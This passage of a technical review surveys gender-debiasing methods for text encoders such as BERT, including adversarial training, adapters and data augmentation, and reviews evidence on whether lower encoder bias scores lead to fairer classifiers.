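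MABEL therefore targets association rather than leakage. It trains the encoder to place the sentences about the girl and the boy equally close to the hypothesis, but doesn't require their embeddings to be the same. The contrastive part even encourages a difference, because it counts the swapped hypothesis about a man as a wrong answer for a premise about a woman.

MABEL improved BERT-base's CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25 to 50.76 and raised its combined StereoSet score from 66.86 to 73.07. Another test uses pairs such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. After further training on this type of task, BERT answered 87.9% of pairs correctly and MABEL 97.7%.

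MABEL's training data closely resemble this test, which could help explain the improvement, but the data alone are not enough. When He and colleagues removed only the alignment part, accuracy fell from 98.3% in that set of experiments to 89.0%, almost as low as BERT's. Removing only the contrastive part lowered it to 88.4%, so the method seems to need both.

### Debiasing conditional on content

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, add a neutral version to each pair. They call an encoder f fair if, for texts with the same content,

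‖f(female) − f(neutral)‖ = ‖f(male) − f(neutral)‖.

The loss converts these two distances to similarities and penalises any difference between them. A second term penalises moving the neutral embedding away from its original position, which keeps the encoder useful and gives the other two versions a fixed reference point. The aim is for embeddings to contain equal amounts of information about each gender, without removing that information, so a text about a father raising a child should still be recognisably about a father.

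Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Gemini each rewrite about 43,000 news sentences in female, male and neutral versions. They chose examples for the prompt by repeatedly picking a faulty rewrite in which the model had high confidence and correcting it by hand. All three versions were correct in 83.4% of cases for Gemini and 82.2% for GPT-3.5, according to a check that counts gendered words. The check uses a word list, so the method still has some of the limitations of word lists.

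It can't detect factual errors either. One rewrite replaced "Rumsfeld", the surname of a former US defence secretary, with "Rachel". An example in the prompt refers to "Mike Bachelet, Chile's first male chief executive". Both changes clearly alter the content, although the definition of fairness depends on the content staying the same.

With the Gemini data, the average effect size on association tests fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for the large version of BERT and from 0.94 to 0.38 for RoBERTa. BERT's average difference between the two distances fell from 0.339 to 0.077. Training with word-list swaps reduced it to 0.081, so Gemini added little by this measure. Gemini helped RoBERTa more, giving a difference of 0.052, compared with 0.166 for word-list swaps.

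Deng and colleagues also tested search, which few papers on debiasing encoders do. For queries on seven topics, they measured how often the encoder preferred the male version of a document, and averaged the deviation from 50%. This average fell from 0.16 to 0.11 for BERT with the Gemini data. But the test has only 236 query-document pairs, or about 17 queries per topic if each comes with a female and a male document. An encoder that chose at random would then have an average deviation of about 0.10, so neither figure is strong evidence of a systematic preference.

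Equal distance from the neutral text doesn't guarantee equal treatment in search. In the example of the two nurses, encoder A's embeddings of the biographies differ only in the sign of the third coordinate. A neutral version with 0 there is equally far from both, so the encoder is fair by this definition, but it ranks her above him for the recruiter's query. Deng and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to a form of independence between gender and the encoded content. However, the proof assumes that the probability of a gendered text depends only on its distance from the neutral one, and so ignores direction.

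### Cues that no word list reaches

The main objection to all these methods is that groups differ in topics, style and names as well as in pronouns. Swapping names addresses the differences in names, at least for common American ones. CDA also partly addresses topics. If the corpus links "ballet" equally to "she" and "he", a model trained on it is less likely to associate ballet with women. But real résumés that mention ballet would still come mostly from women, and a probe trained on labelled résumés could learn this.

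Training on pairs of embeddings does even less about such cues, because a swap leaves them in both versions. FairFil's contrastive term rewards the filter for keeping whatever the two versions share, since shared content helps match a sentence to its partner. If both mention a sorority, the filter is rewarded for keeping that information. Deng and colleagues' method likewise holds the neutral embedding in place, along with any cues left in the neutral text. MABEL compares the two versions only with each other, so a cue that appears in both adds nothing to its alignment loss.

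How serious this is depends on the goal. If the goal is to treat a résumé the same whether it says "she" or "he", topics can stay, which preserves information about people's experience. If it is to hide gender or to give women and men similar results overall, swapping is not enough. An eraser fitted to labelled texts can detect cues that aren't on the word list, but it may also remove information about occupation, as the experiments on biographies showed.

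In principle, a language model could rewrite the topics too, but this would require an assumption about what a woman's résumé would have contained if she were a man. Replacing "netball" with "rugby" relies on the stereotype that the method is supposed to weaken, and replacing five years of part-time work with full-time work changes the candidate's qualifications.

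## Fine-tuning an encoder to ignore an attribute

Word lists miss cues to gender such as sororities and hobbies, but a developer with texts labelled by gender can train the encoder to ignore them. This adds a term to the training loss that penalises embeddings from which gender can be predicted. Other added losses use word lists and aim to reduce associations with gender instead. Training with either kind of loss changes the weights of the encoder or of small modules attached to it.

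### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal is a training device that makes an encoder worse for a classifier that is trying to predict the attribute. In the version that Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested, an encoder h turns a text x into an embedding. A task head c predicts the task label y from the embedding, and an attribute head a, also called the adversary, predicts the protected attribute z from the same embedding. Training has two goals:

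- The attribute head minimises L(a(h(x)), z).
- The encoder and the task head minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(a(h(x)), z).

L is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the attribute's weight. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the attribute head predicts poorly.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the attribute head lets ordinary software train for both goals at once. The layer passes the embedding forward unchanged. When training works backwards to adjust the weights, the layer multiplies the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each weight) by −λ. The attribute head therefore learns normally, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient.

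Suppose raising one encoder weight would increase the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the attribute loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training on both losses would lower the weight, which reduces both losses. With gradient reversal and λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training raises the weight and increases both losses. With λ = 0.5, the gradient is 0.05, so training lowers the weight slightly, which reduces the task loss.

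### A fresh probe succeeds where the adversary failed

Elazar and Goldberg trained small encoders on about 160,000 tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, and the other was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's gender, age and race, with dialect standing in for race. The data contained equal numbers of every combination of task label and attribute value, so guessing either one would give 50% accuracy, and knowing the attribute didn't help with the task.

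During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which suggests that the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same data.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
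| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but very little for gender and age. In the first row, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the new probe's was 56.0%. On tweets that neither the encoder nor the adversary had seen, the probe reached 59.7%.

A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only to make the current attribute head fail. If the head relies on a coordinate being positive for women, the encoder can reverse the coordinate's sign. The head then fails until it adapts, but the coordinate is as informative as before, so a probe trained on the finished embeddings can use it.

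Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had simply memorised how to hide the attributes in its training tweets. New probes recovered the attributes from those tweets too, with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so it had not. They also found that the tweets for which the probes consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words, which may not have appeared often enough in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them.

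### Stronger adversaries and other losses

Using a larger attribute head, a higher λ or several attribute heads reduced leakage in some cases. For sentiment and race, five heads reduced the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two heads raised it to 57.4% and tripling λ raised it to 60.2%. With λ = 5 or with ten heads, the encoder failed to learn the sentiment task. No setting worked best in every case, and none stopped the leakage completely.

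The problem was greater when the attribute was associated with the task. Elazar and Goldberg built a version of the data in which one racial group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. Five heads reduced the probe's accuracy from 73.5% to 58.6%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. Sentiment accuracy may have fallen partly because the model could rely less on race, which had become a clue to sentiment.

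*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) describes two later responses. One trains several attribute heads and keeps them orthogonal so that they capture different information. The other drops the adversary and minimises an estimate of the mutual information between the embedding and the attribute.

Replacing the adversary with another loss does not necessarily remove more information about the attribute. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian et al., 2022) compared gradient reversal with a loss based on maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between groups that LEOPARD also minimises. Both were used to fine-tune BERT to predict occupations from biographies without names or pronouns. A new probe still identified gender with 67.2% accuracy without debiasing, 61.7% with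 the discrepancy loss and 56.9% with gradient reversal using five attribute heads. Occupation accuracy was about 84% in all three cases.

### Context-Debias

Context-Debias, from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, uses two word lists instead of labelled texts. Attribute words, such as "she" and "he", should keep their gender. Target words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should be neutral. For each attribute word a, the method averages the word's vectors in layer i over many sentences to get v_i(a). The first loss is

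L_i = Σ [v_i(a) · E_i(t, x)]²,

where E_i(t, x) is the vector of target word t in sentence x, and the sum covers all attribute words, target words and sentences. The loss is zero when every target vector is perpendicular to every attribute vector. The second loss is the squared distance between the new and original vectors of all words, in all layers, in sentences that contain attribute words. Training minimises 0.2 times the first loss plus 0.8 times the second.

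This requires more than hard debiasing does. Suppose that "she" has the vector (1, 1), "he" has (1, −1) and "nurse" has (0.5, 0.4). The dot products are 0.9 and 0.1, so L_i = 0.82. Moving "nurse" to (0.5, 0) would make it equally close to both pronouns, but L_i would still be 0.5. L_i reaches zero only if "nurse" moves to (0, 0), which also erases its first coordinate. That coordinate might represent being a person, which is information about nurses that a search engine needs.

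Kaneko and Bollegala tried six settings. Token-level debiasing applies the first loss to the target word alone, while sentence-level debiasing applies it to every token in the sentence. Either can act on the first layer, the last layer or all layers. They ran three gender association tests on five models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA. The table shows the average absolute effect size over all 15 results, which is 0.70 without debiasing.

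| Layers | Token level | Sentence level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| First | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Last | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Token-level debiasing in all layers worked best, on average and for each of the five models. Kaneko and Bollegala suggest that it acts more directly on the target word. Debiasing only the last layer gave a slightly worse average than no debiasing.

Some of the improvement has little to do with gender. As a control, Kaneko and Bollegala drew the target and attribute words at random from the combined lists, which reduced the average to 0.60. Another test used sentence pairs like MABEL's, in which neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. The average probability that a large version of BERT assigned to the correct answer, "neutral", rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with Context-Debias. With the random words it rose to 85.8%, which is more than half of that gain.

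How much fine-tuning harms general language performance depends on the model. BERT's average score on five language tasks fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7 and ALBERT's from 79.2 to 67.5. Fine-tuning with the random words damaged RoBERTa and ALBERT about as much, so the fine-tuning itself seems to be the cause. These two models' low association scores may partly reflect this damage, since an encoder that loses information in general also represents fewer stereotypes.

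### Gender-tuning

*Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combines debiasing with training for a task. It hides the gendered words in each training example and uses a masked language model to fill the gaps. "With his usual intelligence and subtlety" might become "with the usual intelligence and subtlety". A classifier then learns to predict the original label from the altered text. The loss is αL_words + (1 − α)L_task, where L_words measures errors in predicting the hidden words and L_task measures errors in predicting the label.

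For BERT trained on film reviews, the average effect size on association tests fell from 0.291 to 0.176, compared with 0.182 for FairFil, and accuracy stayed at about 92%. When random words were hidden instead, the effect size rose to 0.331, so the choice of words mattered here. But the language model doesn't reliably remove gender. In a sample of 300 examples, 46% of the replacements were neutral, 17% switched gender, and 36% kept the original word or its gender. The method also depends on a word list, and Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues did not test for leakage.

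### Debiasing adapters

An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a model whose other weights stay fixed. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, put one in each of BERT's 12 layers. It computes

Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r,

where r is the layer's output for a token and h is the same output after normalisation. The matrix D compresses h from 768 numbers to 48, g is a nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to 768. The 12 adapters add about 885,000 weights to BERT's 110 million. Lauscher and colleagues trained only the adapters, using counterfactual data augmentation on 105 million sentences. They named the method ADELE, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of debiasing methods, includes an implementation.

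After BERT was fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are, it scored "A nurse is walking" differently depending on whether the sentence was paired with one about a man or one about a woman. The adapters reduced the average gap across such sentences from 0.313 to 0.121 without lowering general accuracy on the task. In a multilingual BERT, adapters trained only on English reduced a measure of occupational bias from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German.

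On an association test for science and the arts, however, the effect size went from 0.79 to −0.98, which is a larger bias in the opposite direction. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (2022) describes a similar overcorrection. A debiasing adapter removed the gender information from words in context, but it made the vectors of words without context more similar to female pronouns than to male ones.

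Lauscher and colleagues also found what they call fairness forgetting. They trained BERT on 392,702 sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested it on gendered sentence pairs like those Kaneko and Bollegala had used.

| Model | "Neutral" answers | Accuracy on the general task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 84.8% |
| With debiasing adapters, all weights trained | 12.7% | 84.1% |
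| With frozen debiasing adapters and a task adapter | 55.7% | 81.3% |

In a separate experiment with smaller training sets, much of the debiasing remained after training on 10,000 examples, but none remained after 25,000. Freezing BERT and the debiasing adapters and training a second adapter for the task appears to prevent this loss, though it lowers accuracy by about three points. This setup was not compared with a task adapter on ordinary BERT, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from the debiasing adapters.

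Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested adapters and Context-Debias for leakage by measuring how easily a probe could extract gender from embeddings of biographies. Context-Debias lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0 to 53.4, close to the ideal of 50, but did not effectively reduce the gender information in the embeddings. Adapters gave mixed results. For a large version of BERT, their measure of gender information in the last layer was 23.1. It fell to 20.3 after fine-tuning on swapped text, and was 12.0 for a model trained from scratch on such text.

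### Adapter fusion and sparse subnetworks

Kumar and colleagues combine adapters with gradient reversal to target leakage directly. They first train a task adapter on the task alone, then one debiasing adapter per attribute using only the reversed gradient. They then freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer on the task and attribute losses together. The fusion layer outputs a weighted average of the adapters' vectors, using attention to compute the weights. Using the task adapter's output instead of the fusion layer's gives the original, biased embedding.

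Hauzenberger and colleagues store the debiasing as a sparse subnetwork, a set of small changes δ to the model's weights θ. The encoder uses θ normally and θ + δ when it should ignore the attribute. The loss for δ combines task errors, the attribute loss and a penalty on the number of nonzero changes. Each subnetwork could change at most 1% of BERT's weights. The subnetwork for gender in tweets needed only 0.01%, while the one for age used the full 1%.

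Both teams trained new nonlinear probes on the finished embeddings and reported the best of five. This makes their results more trustworthy than an adversary's score. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting occupations from biographies and at detecting hate speech in tweets. A probe that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

| Study and method | Occupation | Gender probe | Hate speech | Dialect probe |
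|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar: no debiasing | 85.1% | 67.2% | 84.8% | 95.9% |
| Kumar: gradient reversal, all weights | 84.2% | 58.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| Kumar: adapter fusion | 84.9% | 58.9% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Hauzenberger: no debiasing | 84.1% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Hauzenberger: gradient reversal, all weights | 84.2% | 56.9% | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| Hauzenberger: subnetwork added after task training | 84.5% | 61.6% | 81.3% | 66.0% |
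| Hauzenberger: subnetwork trained alongside the task | 84.2% | 53.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% |

The modules removed about as much information about the attribute as retraining the whole model did, with little loss in performance on either task. The best subnetwork made gender almost undetectable, but dialect remained easy to detect with every method.

Separate modules also made it easier to remove two attributes at once. Kumar and colleagues used a small version of BERT on tweets labelled with the author's gender and age. Retraining all its weights to hide both attributes hid gender less well than targeting gender alone, with the gender probe scoring 59.1% instead of 54.6%. Fusing two adapters lowered the score to 53.3%. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained two subnetworks independently and added both to BERT's weights. Each attribute stayed about as well hidden as when its subnetwork was used alone.

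### What switching a module on and off leaves unsolved

With modules, one model can use gender in a search about pregnancy and ignore it in a search for job candidates, but someone still has to decide which requests should use it. Queries encoded with a module may not match documents encoded without it, so a company might have to store two vectors for every document, or four to cover every combination of two modules. Neither team tested its modules in search.

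The training remains unstable. The two studies applied gradient reversal to all of BERT's weights on the same hate speech data, but the dialect probe scored 73.0% in one and 84.5% in the other. Hauzenberger and colleagues advise caution about their results on this dataset because the results varied so much between runs. They suspect that the dataset's 62,000 tweets are too few.

Gradient reversal also needs every training text to be labeled for the attribute, and many companies don't have such labels for their users or documents. The dialect labels in the hate speech data came from a statistical model, so the modules were trained to remove that model's predictions, including its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues warn that what a module learns from one collection may not transfer to other kinds of text.

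A separate module also does not guarantee that the debiasing will last. A subnetwork consists of corrections to particular weights, and fine-tuning those weights further could make the corrections out of date. Lauscher and colleagues' experiment suggests keeping both the encoder and the module frozen, but a company that wants to adapt its encoder to new documents would then have to use another adapter or retrain the debiasing module.

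## Whether debiased encoders make classifiers fairer

Most of the experiments so far measured bias in the encoder itself, with an association test or a probe. A company that sorts job applications cares more about the decisions of the classifier it builds on the encoder. Several teams have tested whether encoders that score as less biased lead to fairer decisions, often by classifying biographies by occupation, and have found that the link is usually weak.

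### Bias-in-Bios and the true-positive-rate gap

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built *Bias in Bios*, the dataset of biographies that many of the erasure experiments used. They searched a large web archive for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The classifier predicts the occupation from the rest of the biography. They inferred gender from the pronouns, so the gender labels are binary.

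The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. The gap for occupation y is

Gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, woman) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, man),

where Y is the true occupation and Ŷ the predicted one. A simple classifier based on which words occur in a biography found 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons. Out of 1,000 surgeons, that is 146 women and 854 men, of whom the classifier finds about 80 and 606. Women are then only 80/686, or 11.6%, of the surgeons it finds, so a recruiter using it would see a list with even fewer women than the original pool.

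The same pattern held across occupations. For three types of classifier, the correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86. Scrubbing names and pronouns made the gaps smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. Classifiers could still predict gender from the scrubbed text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, in a sample where guessing would give 50%.

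A classifier with no gap can still violate demographic parity, which requires it to give a label to the same share of each group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men are surgeons. A classifier that correctly labels 70% of the surgeons in each group, and labels nobody else as one, has no gap. But it labels 7% of the women and 21% of the men as surgeons. Labelling equal shares would make its errors unequal, as in the earlier example of 80 female and 20 male nurses.

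Leakage is also separate from unequal errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural classifier gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations with little or no gap, so a classifier can use gender without making unequal errors. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues' retrained classifier still had a gap after LEACE had erased gender from its embeddings.

### Five debiasing methods compared

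Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, applied five methods to BERT, two related models and GPT-2. The methods were counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), INLP, Sent-Debias, dropout and Self-Debias. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during further training. Self-Debias prompts a model to produce biased text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt makes likely.

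The table shows their results for gender bias in BERT. The ideal score is 0 for SEAT and 50 for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and higher scores on it are better.

| Method | SEAT, average effect size | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 77.74 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 76.28 |
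| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 76.76 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | – |
| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 77.81 |

INLP did best on all three bias tests for gender, but it worsened the scores on all three for race, raising the CrowS-Pairs score from 62.33 to 67.96. CDA and dropout worsened BERT's SEAT average for gender and improved it for race and religion. All four methods that can be assessed with SEAT raised GPT-2's average for gender, although GPT-2 had shown no significant gender bias on SEAT before debiasing.

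Only Self-Debias improved the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores of both BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion. But it changes only word probabilities and leaves the embeddings unchanged, so it can't help a classifier that uses them.

Some of the improvements may simply reflect damage to the models. A model that chose words at random would get the ideal StereoSet score of 50, and most of the methods made the models worse at predicting text. Sent-Debias, for example, raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5.

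GLUE scores changed little, and Meade and colleagues suggest this may be because fine-tuning helps a model relearn what debiasing removed. If so, fine-tuning could also bring back gender associations. GLUE can't show whether this happens, because it measures how many errors a model makes, not which groups the errors affect.

### The argument for debiasing once

If debiasing an encoder once made every later use fairer, the developers of each classifier would need neither gender labels nor expertise in fairness. The argument for this depends on four premises:

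1. A better bias score means that the encoder has lost the bias, and not merely that the test no longer detects it.
2. The improvement survives later training on a task.
3. The classifier's unequal errors come mainly from the encoder and not from the classifier's own training data.
4. The bias measured in the encoder is the kind that causes unfairness in each later task.

### Do encoder scores track outcomes?

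If the fourth premise were true, encoders with lower bias scores would generally produce fairer systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using word2vec and fastText word vectors. They made the vectors more or less biased by changing the balance of stereotyped sentences in the training text, or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They fed each set of vectors, unchanged, into systems for detecting hate speech or linking pronouns to people, and compared WEAT effect sizes with gaps in precision and recall across hundreds of trained models.

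Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation that held across all the conditions. For pronoun resolution, where both measures concern gender and careers, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec but absent with fastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, it was positive when they altered the finished vectors and negative when they altered the training text. In Spanish, they found almost no positive correlations. The study didn't include sentence encoders, but they doubted that more complex models would behave more predictably.

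Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They measured how much each model's CEAT scores varied between groups. They then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and measured how much false alarm rates varied between groups. The correlations between the two measures for gender, race and religion ranged from −0.12 to 0.28, below the roughly 0.46 needed for significance at the 5% level with 19 models. In hate speech detection, a score based on word probabilities correlated with false alarms at 0.73 for race but −0.38 for religion.

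### The influence of the classifier's training data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether changing the encoder changes the classifier. They applied Sent-Debias to RoBERTa's word embeddings at many strengths, including negative ones that add bias, then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from scrubbed biographies. They measured the encoder's bias by how strongly RoBERTa preferred "he" or "she" in sentences about an occupation. Debiasing reduced this preference, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons as female ones. Across occupations, the gender gaps in error rates without debiasing correlated at 0.96 with those at 50 times the normal strength.

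A more telling comparison used a RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned no stereotypes before fine-tuning. It was less accurate than the pretrained model (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but the two models' gaps in error rates correlated at 0.93. This is strong evidence against the third premise, since the random model's gaps can't have come from pretraining.

Steed and colleagues then used regression to separate the influence of the encoder from that of the training data. A 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation's training data was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A large reduction in the encoder's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the encoder mattered more, but still less than the training data.

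However, balancing the number of men and women in each occupation barely changed the result for the pretrained model. The percentage of women is only a rough indicator of what the classifier learns, and the biographies of male and female surgeons still differ when there are equal numbers of each.

### Debiasing that a new classifier undoes

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) instead debiased the classifier's training data, fine-tuned RoBERTa on it, and measured how the encoder had changed. They then retrained only the classification layer. In the table, extractability measures how easily a probe can learn gender from the embeddings. The last two columns give the correlation between an occupation's true-positive-rate gap and its percentage of women, before and after retraining.

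| Training data | Extractability | CEAT | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies to balance the data made the classifier look much fairer, but most of the bias returned with a new classification layer. The encoder had kept nearly all its gender information, and the first classification layer had stopped using it. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The result is evidence against the second premise, because every new use of an encoder needs a new classification layer. CEAT scores did not indicate that the bias could return, because they were almost the same in all four cases.

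Low extractability doesn't guarantee fairness either. Scrubbing made gender hardest to extract but lowered the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70. Balancing by removal had a much larger effect here than in Steed and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Steed's team had already scrubbed the pronouns, or because the two teams summarised the gaps differently.

Debiasing lasted better when the task was linking pronouns to people. Adding gender-swapped sentences to the training data reduced the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After retraining, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model trained on the original data.

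### Three debiased encoders on the same task

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, measured the effects of three debiasing methods in both the encoder and the finished classifier. They fine-tuned each encoder on biographies from 14 occupations, the seven with the highest percentage of women and the seven with the highest percentage of men. They trained a probe to separate words such as "queen" and "king", then used it to predict the stereotyped gender of words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The last column shows how much the predicted probability of the correct occupation changed, on average, when the gendered words in a biography were swapped. The results are for the large version of BERT.

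| Encoder | SEAT effect size | Probe accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| Context-Debias | 0.260 | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Sent-Debias | 1.675 | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 |

None of the methods clearly changed the true-positive-rate gap, which had a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03. Context-Debias scored very well on SEAT but made no difference to the classifier. It also worsened a score based on word probabilities, from 1.30 to 1.65, so whether the encoder looks less biased depends on the test. The probe results also count against the first premise, because a simple classifier could still guess the stereotypes from every debiased encoder more than half the time.

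Sent-Debias almost eliminated the effect of swapping "she" and "he", an improvement that SEAT did not detect. This is expected, because the method removes the direction that separates such pairs of sentences. The result would be enough for a company that wants the same outcome for biographies that differ only in gendered words. The error gap remained because real biographies of women and men differ in more than those words. When Tokpo and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, Sent-Debias again reduced the effect of a swap, from 0.116 to 0.069, but the true-positive-rate gap rose from 0.044 to 0.074.

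Changing the classifier's own training data worked about as well or better. With the original encoder, adding a gender-swapped copy of each biography reduced the effect of a swap to 0.008 and the gap to 0.122. Combining this with the CDA encoder gave the lowest gap, 0.116. Tokpo and colleagues consider this combination the best, and another model, ALBERT, showed a similar pattern. However, the differences in the gap are still within the margin of error.

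### Better-matched and less noisy tests

Defenders of encoder scores can reply that many of these studies compared measures of different things. CEAT's usual lists contain pleasant and unpleasant words, whereas a toxicity classifier reacts to insults. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with words typical of toxic and non-toxic comments, all six correlations with classifier outcomes increased:

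| Task | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study using WEAT word lists taken from each task's test data. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun-linking task but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even in the pronoun task, when the WEAT score was zero, accuracy differed by about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

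Measuring encoder bias on the task's own texts therefore helps predict outcomes, but it weakens the case for debiasing an encoder once for all tasks. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation found by Orgad and colleagues disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the encoder measure used different texts from the task. If a score predicts outcomes only when it is computed on the task's own data, a developer needs a new score for every task and might as well measure the classifier directly.

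Noise is another possible reason for the weak correlations. The expected correlation between two noisy measures is the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities, or how well each measure correlates with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. Encoder scores do seem unreliable. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that they are often inconsistent when researchers change the templates, the choice of embedding or the formula. Encoder bias may therefore matter more than the correlations suggest, but this doesn't help a developer who has only the noisy score.

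### Cases where debiasing carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) report the main positive result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned an encoder on one or more tasks with an added loss that reduces bias, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a new task without further debiasing. Their tasks were detecting hate speech, detecting toxic comments, predicting occupations and linking pronouns to the words they refer to. The final models were less biased than models fine-tuned from an ordinary encoder, though Jin and colleagues say that challenges remain.

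This result doesn't necessarily contradict Steed and colleagues, who see the two findings as compatible. Jin and colleagues reduced bias while training the encoder for a task similar to the later ones, whereas Sent-Debias removes a direction estimated from pairs of general sentences. The result from Jin and colleagues supports debiasing for a family of related tasks more than for every use.

*The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, did change the model's bias in a later task. Double-Hard Debias likewise reduced stereotyped errors in linking pronouns to the people they refer to. In both cases the debiasing acted on vectors for individual words. The pronoun task depends directly on how those vectors relate gender to occupation, while biographies give a classifier many other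 clues.

### What is known about current embedding models

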